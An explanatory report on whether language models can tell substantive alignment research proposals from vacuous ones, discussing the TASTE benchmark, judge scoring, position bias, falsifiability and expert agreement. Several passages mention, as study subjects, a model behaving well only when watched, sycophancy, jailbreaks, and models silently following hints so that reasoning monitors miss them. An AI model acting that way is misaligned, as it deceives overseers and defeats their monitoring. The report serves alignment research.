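# Can language models tell substantive alignment proposals from vacuous ones?

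## What is being asked, and how a model is tested as a judge

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now write alignment research proposals in bulk, but it is much less clear whether they can judge them. The hardest part of judging may be telling a *substantive* proposal from a *vacuous* one. A substantive proposal is specific, could be shown to be wrong, and addresses a mechanism by which AI systems go wrong. A vacuous proposal is worded like a research plan but commits its author to nothing that could fail or matter.

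### What an alignment proposal looks like

An alignment proposal is a technique or research plan meant to make AI systems safe or keep them acting as intended. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes three kinds of work a proposal might describe: running experiments, thinking through what to aim for and how to measure it, and directly improving a particular system's alignment, for instance by changing its training data.

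"Structural Interventions for CoT Faithfulness" is a short, real example of the experimental kind of proposal. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning "faithful" when it reflects what produced the answer, which it does not always do. The proposal starts from a finding that splitting a question into smaller ones makes the reasoning more faithful. The plan is to list other format changes that might do the same, such as telling the model to check its work or cite its sources, then try them on existing faithfulness tests with a couple of models and see whether the effects of the successful ones add up. Success would mean finding several changes with "meaningful faithfulness improvement".

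A language model wrote that proposal. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) picked it and one other from 40 model-written drafts and entered both in a selection round for a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic, without telling the selectors where they came from. Nobody noticed that a model had written either one. The proposal on faithful reasoning came last of 74, and the other came 37th.

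### Why software cannot do the checking

Some research tasks have a clear test of success, such as whether a proof is valid or whether the code for an experiment runs. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call these tasks crisp. They call a task fuzzy when it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Work on making models more capable is mostly crisp, because researchers can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the model and repeat. In alignment, the most important question is whether a deployed model will take a harmful action its developers did not intend. Researchers can't safely test this directly, since they would have to put a powerful system in a position to do serious damage. They therefore study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and have to judge how much the stand-ins reveal.

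Baig and colleagues give two reasons for the difficulty. Much safety research forecasts risks from systems that do not exist yet, and some of it, such as detecting deception, depends on working out what a model believes or intends. The plan on faithful reasoning has both problems. Researchers could measure changes in its benchmark scores, but whether the same techniques would reveal the motives of a more capable future model is open to argument.

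Some alignment proposals can be tested so quickly and scored so easily that there is little need to judge them in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods against ten known failures, including sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards). Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip and could be scored on public benchmarks. The paper version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits its conclusions to measurable problems like these and warns that they may not carry over to open-ended research. Judgement in advance matters when a trial is slow or expensive, or when its result is ambiguous. For example, a project in the fellowship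 mentioned above takes two people four months.

### Why it became a practical question

Having experts review research proposals is far more expensive than having a model draft them. To build TASTE, a test of how well models judge safety proposals, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 drafts for each research question, then narrowed these down to 135 proposals, three per question. Four experienced safety researchers rated the proposals for each question. Each researcher spent 90 minutes rating the proposals for five questions and another 60 minutes discussing disagreements with a partner. At that rate, reviewing 135 short proposals took about 90 hours of expert time. Chen and colleagues estimate that an automated researcher costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

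Laboratories also hope to hand over much more of the work. Bowkis and colleagues describe one leading plan for aligning systems far beyond human ability, which is to let AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. Agents that choose their own projects would need what people in the field call research taste. The entry *Research Taste* on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, defines this as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry".

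Models already help select alignment proposals. In the TASTE pipeline, Opus 4.6 graded its own drafts and kept the best of every four (best-of-N selection), so humans saw only proposals that a model had already selected.

### Scoring the judge

A *judge model* is a language model set to score or compare pieces of work. Testing one requires a collection of items that each already have an accepted answer, called the *gold label*. The test counts this answer as correct, but that doesn't guarantee it is. In TASTE, the gold label is one researcher's preference between two proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracts the original research plans from finished machine-learning papers and bases its gold labels on the marks peer reviewers gave those papers.

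There are two common ways to put the question. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two proposals and picks the better one, or gives a probability that the first is better. In *single scoring*, it sees one proposal at a time and gives a mark, say from 1 to 5, and the tester then checks which of any two scored higher. Both methods produce an *agreement rate*, usually called accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which the judge's preference matches the gold label. Random guessing would get 50%. The realistic ceiling is below 100% because experts disagree with each other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers match TASTE's gold labels 77% of the time.

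It is unsettled whether models judge better by comparing pairs or by scoring items one at a time. *SCAN* (2025) cites earlier studies in which pairwise comparison was usually more reliable, but notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of items. For 80 drafts that means 3,160 pairs, against 80 single readings. When Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added irrelevant features that judges like, about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of single scores. This weakness matters more here than the number of comparisons, and it counts against relying on pairs alone if the worry is text that merely sounds good.

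A judge that works as a gatekeeper, approving or rejecting each proposal, needs different measures. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of bad proposals it approves, and its *recall* is the share of good ones it approves. (Testers also report recall on bad proposals, meaning the share the judge rejects, which is one minus the false-positive rate.) Neither number is useful alone, as the results of Ho and colleagues show. They asked 12 models, most of them current in early 2026, whether each of 1,099 research plans was methodologically sound. On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound plans but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. A stricter instruction, to assume a plan was unsound unless it was clearly strong, cut the false-positive rate to 19.9% but also cut recall to 36.2%. Under that instruction, GPT-5.4 rejected every plan, so its false-positive rate and its recall were both zero.

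Accuracy alone would hide much of this. Because 641 of the 1,099 plans are labeled "sound", a judge that approved every plan would be right 58% of the time.

### Why testers swap the order

Judge models often favour a proposal because of where it appears on the page. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders, with no option to call a tie. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. The direction of the bias also varies. Earlier studies mostly found a preference for the first item, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference.

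The same problem also occurs when models judge safety proposals instead of summaries. On TASTE, swapping the order moved some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Part of that is randomness, since Baig and colleagues found that repeating the question in the same order moved some models' answers about as far.

The remedy for position bias is to ask about each pair twice, once in each order, and average the scores. A judge that always picks the first item then scores 50%, the same as chance.

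### Ten pairs, worked through

Suppose an expert has compared ten pairs of proposals, labelled A and B in each pair. A judge model reads each pair twice, once in each order, and each time gives the probability that A is better. The tester averages the two probabilities and counts an average above 50% as a vote for A. The numbers below are invented.

| Pair | Expert prefers | Judge's probability for A, with A shown first | Same, with A shown second | Average | Judge's pick | Match? |
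|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90% | 80% | 85% | A | yes |
| 2 | B | 40% | 20% | 30% | B | yes |
| 3 | A | 70% | 40% | 55% | A | yes |
| 4 | B | 80% | 60% | 70% | A | no |
| 5 | A | 80% | 70% | 75% | A | yes |
| 6 | B | 60% | 20% | 40% | B | yes |
| 7 | A | 60% | 30% | 45% | B | no |
| 8 | B | 30% | 10% | 20% | B | yes |
| 9 | A | 90% | 60% | 75% | A | yes |
| 10 | B | 70% | 40% | 55% | A | no |

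The judge matched the expert on seven of the ten pairs, an accuracy of 70%. Under the rule TASTE uses, an average of exactly 50% would have earned half a point. This judge tends to favour whichever option it sees first, and swapping the order changes its verdict in four of the pairs (3, 6, 7 and 10). If the tester had shown each pair only once, the same judge would have scored nine out of ten with the expert's favourite always first, but five out of ten with it always second.

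A score of 70% on ten pairs is very weak evidence of a judge's accuracy, because a coin gets seven or more right about one time in six. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that in repeated tests it would contain the judge's true accuracy 95% of the time. For seven out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 40% to 89%, so the judge might be excellent or might be guessing.

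The choice of formula matters at this size. The textbook margin of error assumes a large sample. If the judge had matched all ten labels, that margin would be zero, wrongly implying that there was no uncertainty about its accuracy. The Wilson interval for the same result is 72% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests in which they knew the true accuracy and found that the textbook intervals missed it too often, even with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson or a Bayesian equivalent. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, offers software that does not report any statistics on fewer than 15 items.

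Real tests use more than ten pairs, but often still too few. TASTE has 92, and guessing on that many can score anywhere between about 40% and 60%. Halving that margin would take nearly 400 pairs, each needing an expert label. The 92 pairs also reuse 50 proposals, some as many as ten times, so they provide less information than 92 independent pairs would.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

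People who ask whether a model can recognise a good proposal may mean any of several things, and the plan on faithful reasoning shows how much those meanings can differ.

**Is it empty?** This depends on what the author has committed to. The plan is thin in places but not vacuous. It names its benchmarks and models, so the format changes could visibly fail to help. But it doesn't specify how much improvement would be "meaningful" or explain why changing the format should make reasoning more faithful.

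**Is it unsound?** Ho and colleagues define soundness as whether the planned experiment can rigorously test the stated hypothesis, so an experiment can be sound even if the hypothesis turns out to be false. Here the worry would be that existing faithfulness benchmarks may not measure faithfulness.

**Is it unimportant?** A careful experiment can answer an unimportant question. In a side study, Baig and colleagues had models compare proposals on importance alone, by asking whose results "would matter more for making advanced AI systems safer". They asked about novelty and feasibility separately.

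**Would experts prefer another?** An expert's preference is a single verdict that combines everything above with the expert's own interests and hunches. The selectors ranked the faithful-reasoning plan last of 74, but the ranking alone doesn't show whether they found it vague, badly designed, unoriginal or just dull.

No known benchmark labels proposals as vacuous. TASTE records preference and SoundnessBench records soundness, so a model's score on either is only indirect evidence of its ability to spot vacuous proposals, and can overstate or understate that ability. A pairwise test always produces a winner, even when both proposals are vacuous. A judge that caught every vacuous proposal could still score 50% on a test whose builders had already removed the vacuous ones.

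## What separates a substantive proposal from a vacuous one

Labeling proposals as vacuous requires a definition that two readers could apply to the same page and reach the same verdict. "Specific, open to refutation and aimed at a real mechanism" is too loose for that. A substantive proposal needs all three qualities. A vacuous one makes no commitment, meaning that no result could count against it or change what anyone does next. Many proposals fall in between, because a proposal can have one of these qualities without the others.

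### Specificity

A proposal is specific if two competent researchers who read it separately would run roughly the same study and agree on what its author claims. Adding detail doesn't always make a proposal more specific. Baig and colleagues told the model that wrote TASTE's proposals to avoid "arbitrary precision", such as promising 120 scenarios when the number makes no difference. They similarly told their human raters that naming the wrong model or dataset is a minor fault, because the team can fix it later. The important details are those that would change what a result means, such as what the researchers compare against and how large an effect they need to see.

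A proposal can be specific and still be vacuous. Suppose someone proposes to compare 12 prompt formats with the standard format on six models and five benchmarks, and lists every one. A laboratory could start on these 360 comparisons immediately, but the author predicts nothing, so no result could count as a failure. Even if none of the formats had any effect, about 18 of the comparisons would look statistically significant at the usual 5% level, roughly half of them in the direction the author hoped for, so the author is almost certain to have good news to report. If nobody would act on the results either, the proposal is vacuous.

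A substantive proposal must be specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong, but it needn't be complete. The TASTE rubric accepts ideas that are slightly too big or not yet fleshed out, provided they already state the central insight.

Model-written proposals seem to fall short more in their approach than in their prose. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark covering four research areas, compares more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the papers that researchers in the same areas went on to publish. The models took up similar tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that people pursued. When experts reviewed both without knowing which was which, the models' proposals trailed the human papers least in presentation and most in expected success. These results measure resemblance to later work and reviewers' forecasts, so they don't show that the proposals were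 empty. They do suggest that good presentation is weak evidence of a workable approach.

### Falsifiability

A proposal is falsifiable if its author names in advance a result that the planned work could produce and that would count against the main claim.

The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to know why some theories of his youth seemed to explain everything. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately attributed it to feelings of inferiority without having seen the child. Popper then imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save it. Adler's theory could explain both men's actions as a need to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting the rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast,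 implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and the theory would have been refuted if astronomers had found no shift.

Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain outcomes, and that the more it rules out, the better. Confirming evidence counts only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that could easily have failed. Testability therefore comes in degrees. "This method will halve the rate of deception" rules out much more than "this method will reduce deception", which rules out more than "this method may help".

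The words "in advance" matter as much as the rest of the definition. Popper insists that researchers agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory, because afterwards its supporters can always reinterpret the theory or the evidence. An author who promises a "meaningful improvement" without saying how much can later call a 2% improvement meaningful.

Falsifiability isn't enough to make a proposal good. The claim "asking a model to explain itself will make its answers longer" would be easy to refute if it were false, but it is hardly worth testing. Popper offered falsifiability as a way to separate empirical science from everything else, and he said that an untestable theory might still be important. His example was Empedocles, whose myth of evolution by trial and error anticipated a scientific theory by more than two thousand years.

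Unlike a theory, a good research plan can begin with a question and no prediction, because sometimes nobody knows enough to make one. The nearest substitute for a result that would refute a prediction is then a decision that depends on the answer. Baig and colleagues told their model grader to check that even a doubter could name something they would change because of the findings. The grid of 360 comparisons could pass that check without a prediction if a team had to choose one prompt format for its product and had agreed to use whichever scored best on new questions.

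### A real mechanism

To meet the third criterion, an author has to identify a chain of causes that leads an AI system to do harm, give some reason to think the chain occurs, and show which link the work would break, detect or measure.

A proposal can be specific and falsifiable and still not address the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose the worry is that a model behaves well only when it believes its developers are watching. Someone proposes to train the model on 10,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, and predicts that it will then refuse at least 95% of the requests on a standard test. This prediction could fail, so the proposal isn't vacuous. But a model that behaves well only when it believes it is being watched would also refuse on a test it recognised, so passing the test would not reduce the worry.

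In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Nate Soares (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made much the same criticism of most of the field. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities start to work far outside its training conditions but its good behaviour does not carry over in the same way. He had argued in an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, that working out how to aim such a system at any goal is harder than choosing the goal. In the 2022 post on various plans, he went through the approaches he knew of and asked whether each would help with this problem if it succeeded.

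Soares roughly counted three approaches that addressed part of the problem, all supported by MIRI, and one or two more that might help if they succeeded wildly. He counted two others that offered small safety gains and at least nine that either assumed the problem away or hoped to avoid it. He also complained of people who study "some local phenomenon of modern systems" with little bearing on the later danger and call it alignment.

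A proposal's relevance should be judged separately from its chance of success. Soares did this when he gave credit to natural abstractions, a line of work that looks for concepts any intelligent system would share, while saying he didn't expect it to work.

The replies to Soares show why the criterion is harder to apply than the other two. He criticised a plan to train AI systems to be truthful, saying it presupposed the ability to aim a system at a chosen concept. The person who wrote most of the alignment appendix to a paper on truthful AI replied that the paper had never offered truthfulness as a solution to the central problem. That seems a fair defence. A critic has to check which mechanism an author claimed to address before complaining that the work misses it.

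Paul Christiano, whose research group's method was also on the list, responded that the sharp left turn itself was too vague to guide research, because Soares had not described what the change would look like inside a system or why particular methods would fail to keep up. He wanted a concrete account, by which he meant one that let people discuss examples of the difficulty, show how they defeat particular approaches, and change their minds if the examples turned out to be wrong, even without a formal theory. John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, objected that finding a faithful concrete version of a problem is sometimes the hard part, and that in those cases researchers who set aside whatever they can't yet make concrete would miss what matters most.

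The sharp left turn is therefore a hard case, a vague but possibly important *threat model* (an account of how an AI system might come to do harm). As critics described it, it is unspecific and gives a tester little to refute, but it isn't vacuous, because most of the field would need to change course if it were true. Christiano's standard is more usable for sorting proposals. Under that standard, a threat model can stay vague for a while, but a plan that would take two people four months should contain at least one concrete case. The drawback, as Wentworth pointed out, is that such a standard favours problems people already know how to describe.

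People can also disagree about whether a mechanism is "real". Rohin Shah replied that he didn't design for a sharp left turn because he thought it unlikely, and Richard Ngo gave Soares's view perhaps 20% credence. Reading a proposal closely won't settle that disagreement. To apply the third criterion, a judge, human or model, needs some view of how AI systems go wrong, and two careful judges with different views will reach different verdicts.

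### Judging the text or its author

Philosophers have studied empty writing as bullshit, which Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, defines by the speaker's indifference to the truth. A liar cares what the truth is because he wants to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care and hides his indifference. On this account, bullshit can be true, and a reader can't identify it without knowing something about the writer's state of mind.

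Indifference to truth is a poor guide to sorting proposals, because reviewers rarely know an author's state of mind and it is unclear what such indifference would amount to in a language model. In *Deeper into Bullshit*, Cohen described another kind of bullshit, common in academic work, that is a property of the text. He called it unclarifiable unclarity, meaning that the writing is obscure and any attempt to make it clear produces something that no longer counts as a version of what the author said. An honest person can write such text, or read it, believe it and repeat it. Cohen advised critics to focus on the text, which they can see, rather than the writer's motives.

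He passed on the philosopher Michael Otsuka's explanation of how honest people come to write this way. Academics who are trying to be profound cut clear sentences when they notice they are shallow, but keep unclear ones because they can't tell whether those are shallow too. Something similar could easily happen to a researcher polishing a grant application.

The individual sentences in a vacuous proposal usually make sense, so such proposals seldom look like the dense philosophy Cohen had in mind. But Cohen also notes that a perfectly clear sentence may have no graspable point in its context, and that a reader may be unable to see why one statement should support another. For example, "We will build a taxonomy of failures" is clear English, but the reader can't tell why having the taxonomy would make the next step work.

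According to Prospect, Frankfurt replied that Cohen had refused to define "clear" and so could not say how much unclarity makes a text bullshit. He added that a text may seem absurd at first because it is original and complex. This is a serious problem when screening proposals, since a judge that rejects whatever it can't paraphrase will reject some good but unfamiliar ideas along with the empty ones. If the author is available, reviewers can ask for an explanation and check whether it contains a definite claim.

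### Other ways to be bad

Vacuity is easy to confuse with other faults. The examples in this table all concern the claim that splitting a question into parts makes a model's written reasoning more faithful to what produced its answer.

| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The claim is clear and false | "Splitting the question makes the reasoning faithful every time." |
| Unsoundness | The planned experiment can't test the claim | "We will ask the model whether its reasoning was faithful." |
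| Triviality | The answer wouldn't change anything | "Splitting the question makes the reasoning longer." |
| Lack of novelty | Researchers already have the answer | "We will repeat a published test on the same models." |
| Vacuity | There is no definite claim | "Structured approaches can support more faithful reasoning." |

A proposal can be wrong only if it commits to a claim, which a vacuous proposal does not do. Popper thought the early Marxist predictions of revolution were testable and had failed. He objected to the followers who then reworked the theory until nothing could contradict it.

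Vacuity is harder to distinguish in practice from unsoundness, the fault that SoundnessBench measures. An unsound proposal makes a claim that its experiment doesn't test. If the claim is loose enough, though, a reviewer can't tell whether the experiment tests it. Hedging can also gradually turn a substantive claim into a vacuous one. "Splitting the question improves faithfulness" becomes "may improve faithfulness", then "may improve faithfulness in some settings", which no experiment of ordinary size could refute.

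### Three tests on two invented proposals

Three quick tests help identify vacuous text: negating the main claim, naming the result that would end the project, and swapping in a different problem. The two proposals below were invented for this report. Both address the problem that a person or program monitoring a model's written reasoning will miss whatever the model leaves out. The first is based partly on work by Han, Lee and Do (2026), who count reasoning as faithful only if it follows a coherent line to the answer and causes that answer. They check the second condition by altering the written reasoning and seeing how this affects the answer.

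> **Can inserting errors into a model's reasoning reveal that it followed a hint?** When a prompt hints at a wrong answer, a model sometimes follows the hint and writes reasoning that never mentions it. We think the hint then determines the answer and the reasoning plays almost no part. We will take 500 questions on which a model silently follows a hint, insert an error into its reasoning, let it finish, and count how often the final answer changes. We will then repeat the test on the same questions without the hint. We predict that the answer will change at least 20 percentage points less often when the hint is present. If the gap is smaller, the method is too weak to use as an alarm and we will stop. Otherwise, monitors will gain a check that doesn't depend on the model mentioning the hint.

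> **Toward robust reasoning transparency for trustworthy oversight.** As models grow more capable, gaps between stated and actual reasoning pose a critical challenge for monitoring. We propose a multi-layered framework that combines causal analysis, adaptive monitoring and structured reasoning to address hidden influences at their source. We will map the space of transparency failures, develop targeted interventions for each, and evaluate them across diverse models and tasks using established metrics. We will refine the framework in light of the results. Success would mean meaningful improvements in transparency while preserving performance. The project will clarify when reasoning can be trusted and lay the groundwork for safer deployment.

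One test, which Cohen credits to Arthur J. Brown, is to **negate the claim**. If adding or removing a "not" doesn't change how plausible a statement seems, the reader hasn't grasped any claim in it. The main claim of the sabotage proposal becomes "the answer will change about as often with the hint as without it", which could well be true and would lead a monitoring team to a different decision. In the framework proposal, it is hard to find anything to negate. "A multi-layered framework cannot address hidden influences at their source" sounds neither more nor less likely than the original. Other sentences fail because their negations are absurd. Nobody would propose to evaluate a method on models that are all alike, or to seek meaningless improvements, so promising diverse models or meaningful improvements commits the author to nothing.

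Cohen offers Brown's test only as a sufficient sign of unclarity. It doesn't catch claims that are clear but impossible to check, such as Cohen's example that people spend much more time thinking about sex than they did a hundred years ago.

**A substantive proposal names a result that would end the project.** The sabotage study would end if the gap were less than 20 points. The framework proposal names no such result, because its author plans to "refine" the framework in light of whatever happens. This test is the easiest to cheat. A writer who expects it can add "we will stop if transparency improves by less than 10%" to the framework proposal, and the sentence will look like a commitment even though nobody has said what transparency is or how to measure it. The reader has to check that the number belongs to a claim whose terms are defined and measurable.

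One sign of a vacuous proposal is that it still makes sense when its problem is swapped for another. The framework proposal reads just as smoothly with "reasoning transparency" replaced by "jailbreak resistance", "hidden influences" by "adversarial prompts", and a few phrases adjusted. The sabotage proposal stops making sense under the same swap, since inserting errors into a model's reasoning is a strange way to study jailbreaks. TASTE's instructions for its proposal writer similarly require every step to be "specific to this exact proposal". The swap test can also show that a plan addresses a different problem from the one it names. The refusal-training plan described earlier fits ordinary misuse much better than it fits a model that behaves well only when watched. But the test can wrongly flag useful work, such as a better statistical method for comparing models, which would survive almost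 any swap because it is meant to be widely used.

None of these tests requires a gold label, which is useful because the best model matched researchers' preferences on only 60% of TASTE's pairs. But a proposal can pass them without being good. The sabotage proposal passes all three and might still be a poor use of 500 questions, because it isn't especially original and an inserted error might disturb a model for reasons unrelated to hints.

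### The proposal that came last

In December 2025, selectors ranked the model-written plan "Structural Interventions for CoT Faithfulness" last of 74. It is harder to classify than either invention. The plan, which Baig and colleagues print in full, sorts twelve possible format changes into four groups: decomposition, verification, constraint and transparency. A team following it would measure accuracy as well as faithfulness.

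The proposal passes the negation test, because "No other format change will improve faithfulness" is plausible and a team looking for easy improvements would want to know if it were true. It does less well on the refutation test. If every change failed, the project would plainly have failed too, but the author describes only what success would look like. Testing twelve changes on two models with two kinds of test makes 48 comparisons, of which two or three would look significant by chance alone. The author set no minimum for how many changes must work or how much they must help, so a determined team could present very weak results as a modest success.

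The plan does worst on the swap test, because nearly every step still makes sense when "accuracy" replaces "faithfulness". Telling a model to check its work or cite its sources even seems to fit better in a plan to improve accuracy. This points to the missing mechanism, since the author never explains why checking its work should make a model disclose what drove its answer rather than write a more careful justification for it. The plan also offers a sample conclusion, "for math tasks, use decomposition; for factual tasks, use verification prompts", although none of its steps compares kinds of task.

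The plan has another fault that only a reader who knows the field would notice. One of the tests it names, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), scores methods for *detecting* unfaithful reasoning, using more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning that four models had already written and experts then labelled. A new prompt format would produce new reasoning with no labels, so the team would have to score it with a detector. If the score rose, they couldn't be sure whether the reasoning had become more faithful or only better at passing the detector. The fault is repairable, because the plan's other kind of test, which gives a model a hint and checks whether the model admits using it, does work on new reasoning. The fault makes the experiment less sound without making the proposal vacuous.

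The plan falls between substantive and vacuous. It is specific about materials but only weakly falsifiable, and it gives almost no mechanism. The first step of the plan that came last is to build a taxonomy. Baig and colleagues later instructed a new proposal generator not to organise ideas by inventing categories, which they called "the most common and most damaging LLM proposal habit".

The proposal's last-place rank is only weak evidence for all this. The other entries, apart from the second model-written one, came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research (a nonprofit AI safety laboratory) and the UK's AI Security Institute. The rank shows that the selectors preferred those entries, but not why or by how much, and this is only one proposal.

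Nobody noticed that a model had written the proposal, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems. Baig and colleagues had put the text into the fellowship's usual format and made small changes of style, and they don't report that anyone asked the selectors to look for machine writing. They suggest that limited review time partly explains why nobody noticed. The trial does show that reviewers can rank a model's proposal low without suspecting that a model wrote it.

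Before the plan reached the selectors, the three researchers had picked it as one of the best of 40 model drafts. One of them read all 40 and passed three to the other two, who chose the final pair. The plan still came last with the selectors. The two groups may have had different tastes, or one of the best model drafts may have been weaker than every human entry.

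## Agreement among experts as the measure of a right answer

A judge model can't agree both with the researchers who picked out the plan on faithful reasoning and with the selectors who ranked it last. Anyone who builds a test for judges has to decide whose verdict counts, and a common policy is to trust experts where they agree with each other. The argument for that policy goes roughly like this:

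1. Nobody can look up which of two untested proposals is really better.
2. Experienced researchers can still pick the better one more often than a coin would.
3. When researchers reach the same verdict separately, that verdict is therefore probably right.
4. So a good judge should usually match the verdicts that experts share.

The reasoning is close to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make their mistakes independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, point out that all such theorems assume one alternative is objectively correct. All three assumptions (a correct answer, competent voters and independent mistakes) are open to doubt for alignment proposals.

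### How TASTE collected its labels

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in safety research. They came from MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, and Constellation, a research centre. They read 135 proposals of about 280 words each, which answered 45 research questions.

The four raters for each question first worked alone, giving every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher). They also rated their confidence on that question as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores, though partners did not have to agree.

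To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the *other* pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's conversation. This is a good design because a persuasive partner can't inflate the figure. Conference data lack this protection, since reviewers' scores converge during discussion. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses public review scores to estimate how often two committees would reach different decisions at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Huang warns that the statistical model wrongly counts some of this convergence as evidence about the paper under review.

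TASTE told its raters to concentrate on areas where they could form preferences that "an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with". This makes the result harder to interpret, because a rater who takes the instruction literally is partly predicting colleagues' views. Some of the agreement may therefore come from raters trying to match the same imagined consensus.

### What raised the agreement

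Working alone, researchers agreed with members of the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. For strong-confidence judgements after discussion, the figure was 68%. The full results are weaker evidence that discussion increased agreement than these two figures suggest.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
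| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It may have made "strong confidence" more informative, for instance because a rater who had misread something found out and either changed the score or became less sure. But the rise from 59% to 68% is based on only 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after, and chance alone would often produce a difference that large.

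Baig and colleagues also checked whether discussion merely pooled two opinions. When they averaged each strong-confidence rater's solo score with the partner's solo score, agreement was 57%, no better than the 59% for solo scores alone. This suggests that discussion does more than average the two opinions, although the test had only 44 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues then admitted a pair of proposals to the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident in both ratings after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the gold label. Most of the resulting pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often nobody else had rated both. To check such a label, they drew a score for each proposal from the researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, and saw which proposal scored higher. On the final 92 pairs,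 the gold labels matched these checks 77% of the time, excluding seven pairs that produced only ties.

The 77% agreement figure depends on which pairs are kept. Before the final step there were 166 pairs, and one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances. Dropping the surplus pairs at random instead of by their fixed rule gives agreement between 70% and 82%. Removing every pair that contains any of the four most frequent proposals leaves 52 pairs, with agreement of about 70%.

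"Expert preference" in TASTE is also mostly the preference of two people. Of the 92 labels, one researcher supplied 38 and another supplied 27, while four of the ten researchers supplied none. Other researchers served as a check, and on 16 pairs of proposals most of the checks contradicted the gold label.

Without confidence ratings and discussion, there might have been no usable signal. In a separate exercise that skipped both steps, Baig and colleagues asked raters to choose between paraphrased human proposals and model-written ones, each about 500 words long. The two kinds of proposal won about equally often, but the raters agreed with each other only about half the time, so the result is probably very weak evidence about the proposals.

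### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions, then had Claude Fable 5 summarise them and sort 129 disagreements by main cause. The last column below is an interpretation of their categories.

| Main cause | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Experiments, some on systems that don't exist yet |
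| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Nothing, unless raters agree on weights first |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | A second reading |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| Doubt about how far a proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

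Misreadings, confusing text and gaps in knowledge make up 32% of the disagreements. These are noise in that the same people would probably resolve them with more time and better information. Doubts about whether a proposal fitted the question are also noise, since the rubric told raters to ignore this.

Another 44% are real differences of view, and these pose a harder problem. Whether a technique will generalise has an answer, even if nobody can find it out this year, but there may be no right answer to how much novelty matters. In one recorded case, a researcher's top choice was a plan to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, because it was simple and foundational. Her partner thought it merely carried out what the question had asked, and preferred a proposal with a newer idea. After the discussion she gave both proposals a 3, he kept his preference, and they agreed to disagree.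 A benchmark's gold label for that pair would mostly reflect which researcher supplied it.

Careful reading doesn't remove disagreement of this kind. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of authors at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. When co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, even though they were unlikely to have misread their own work. Beygelzimer and colleagues take this as a sign that it may be impossible to measure the merits of research objectively.

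So the first step of the argument is ambiguous. "Nobody can look up the answer" suggests that an answer exists, and for perhaps a fifth of the disagreements in TASTE that isn't clear. This should be less of a problem for judging vacuity than for judging general quality, because a rater who values novelty and one who values feasibility have the same reason to reject a plan with no specific commitments. But TASTE's overall scores can't show whether they would agree about such a plan.

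### How accurate are the labels?

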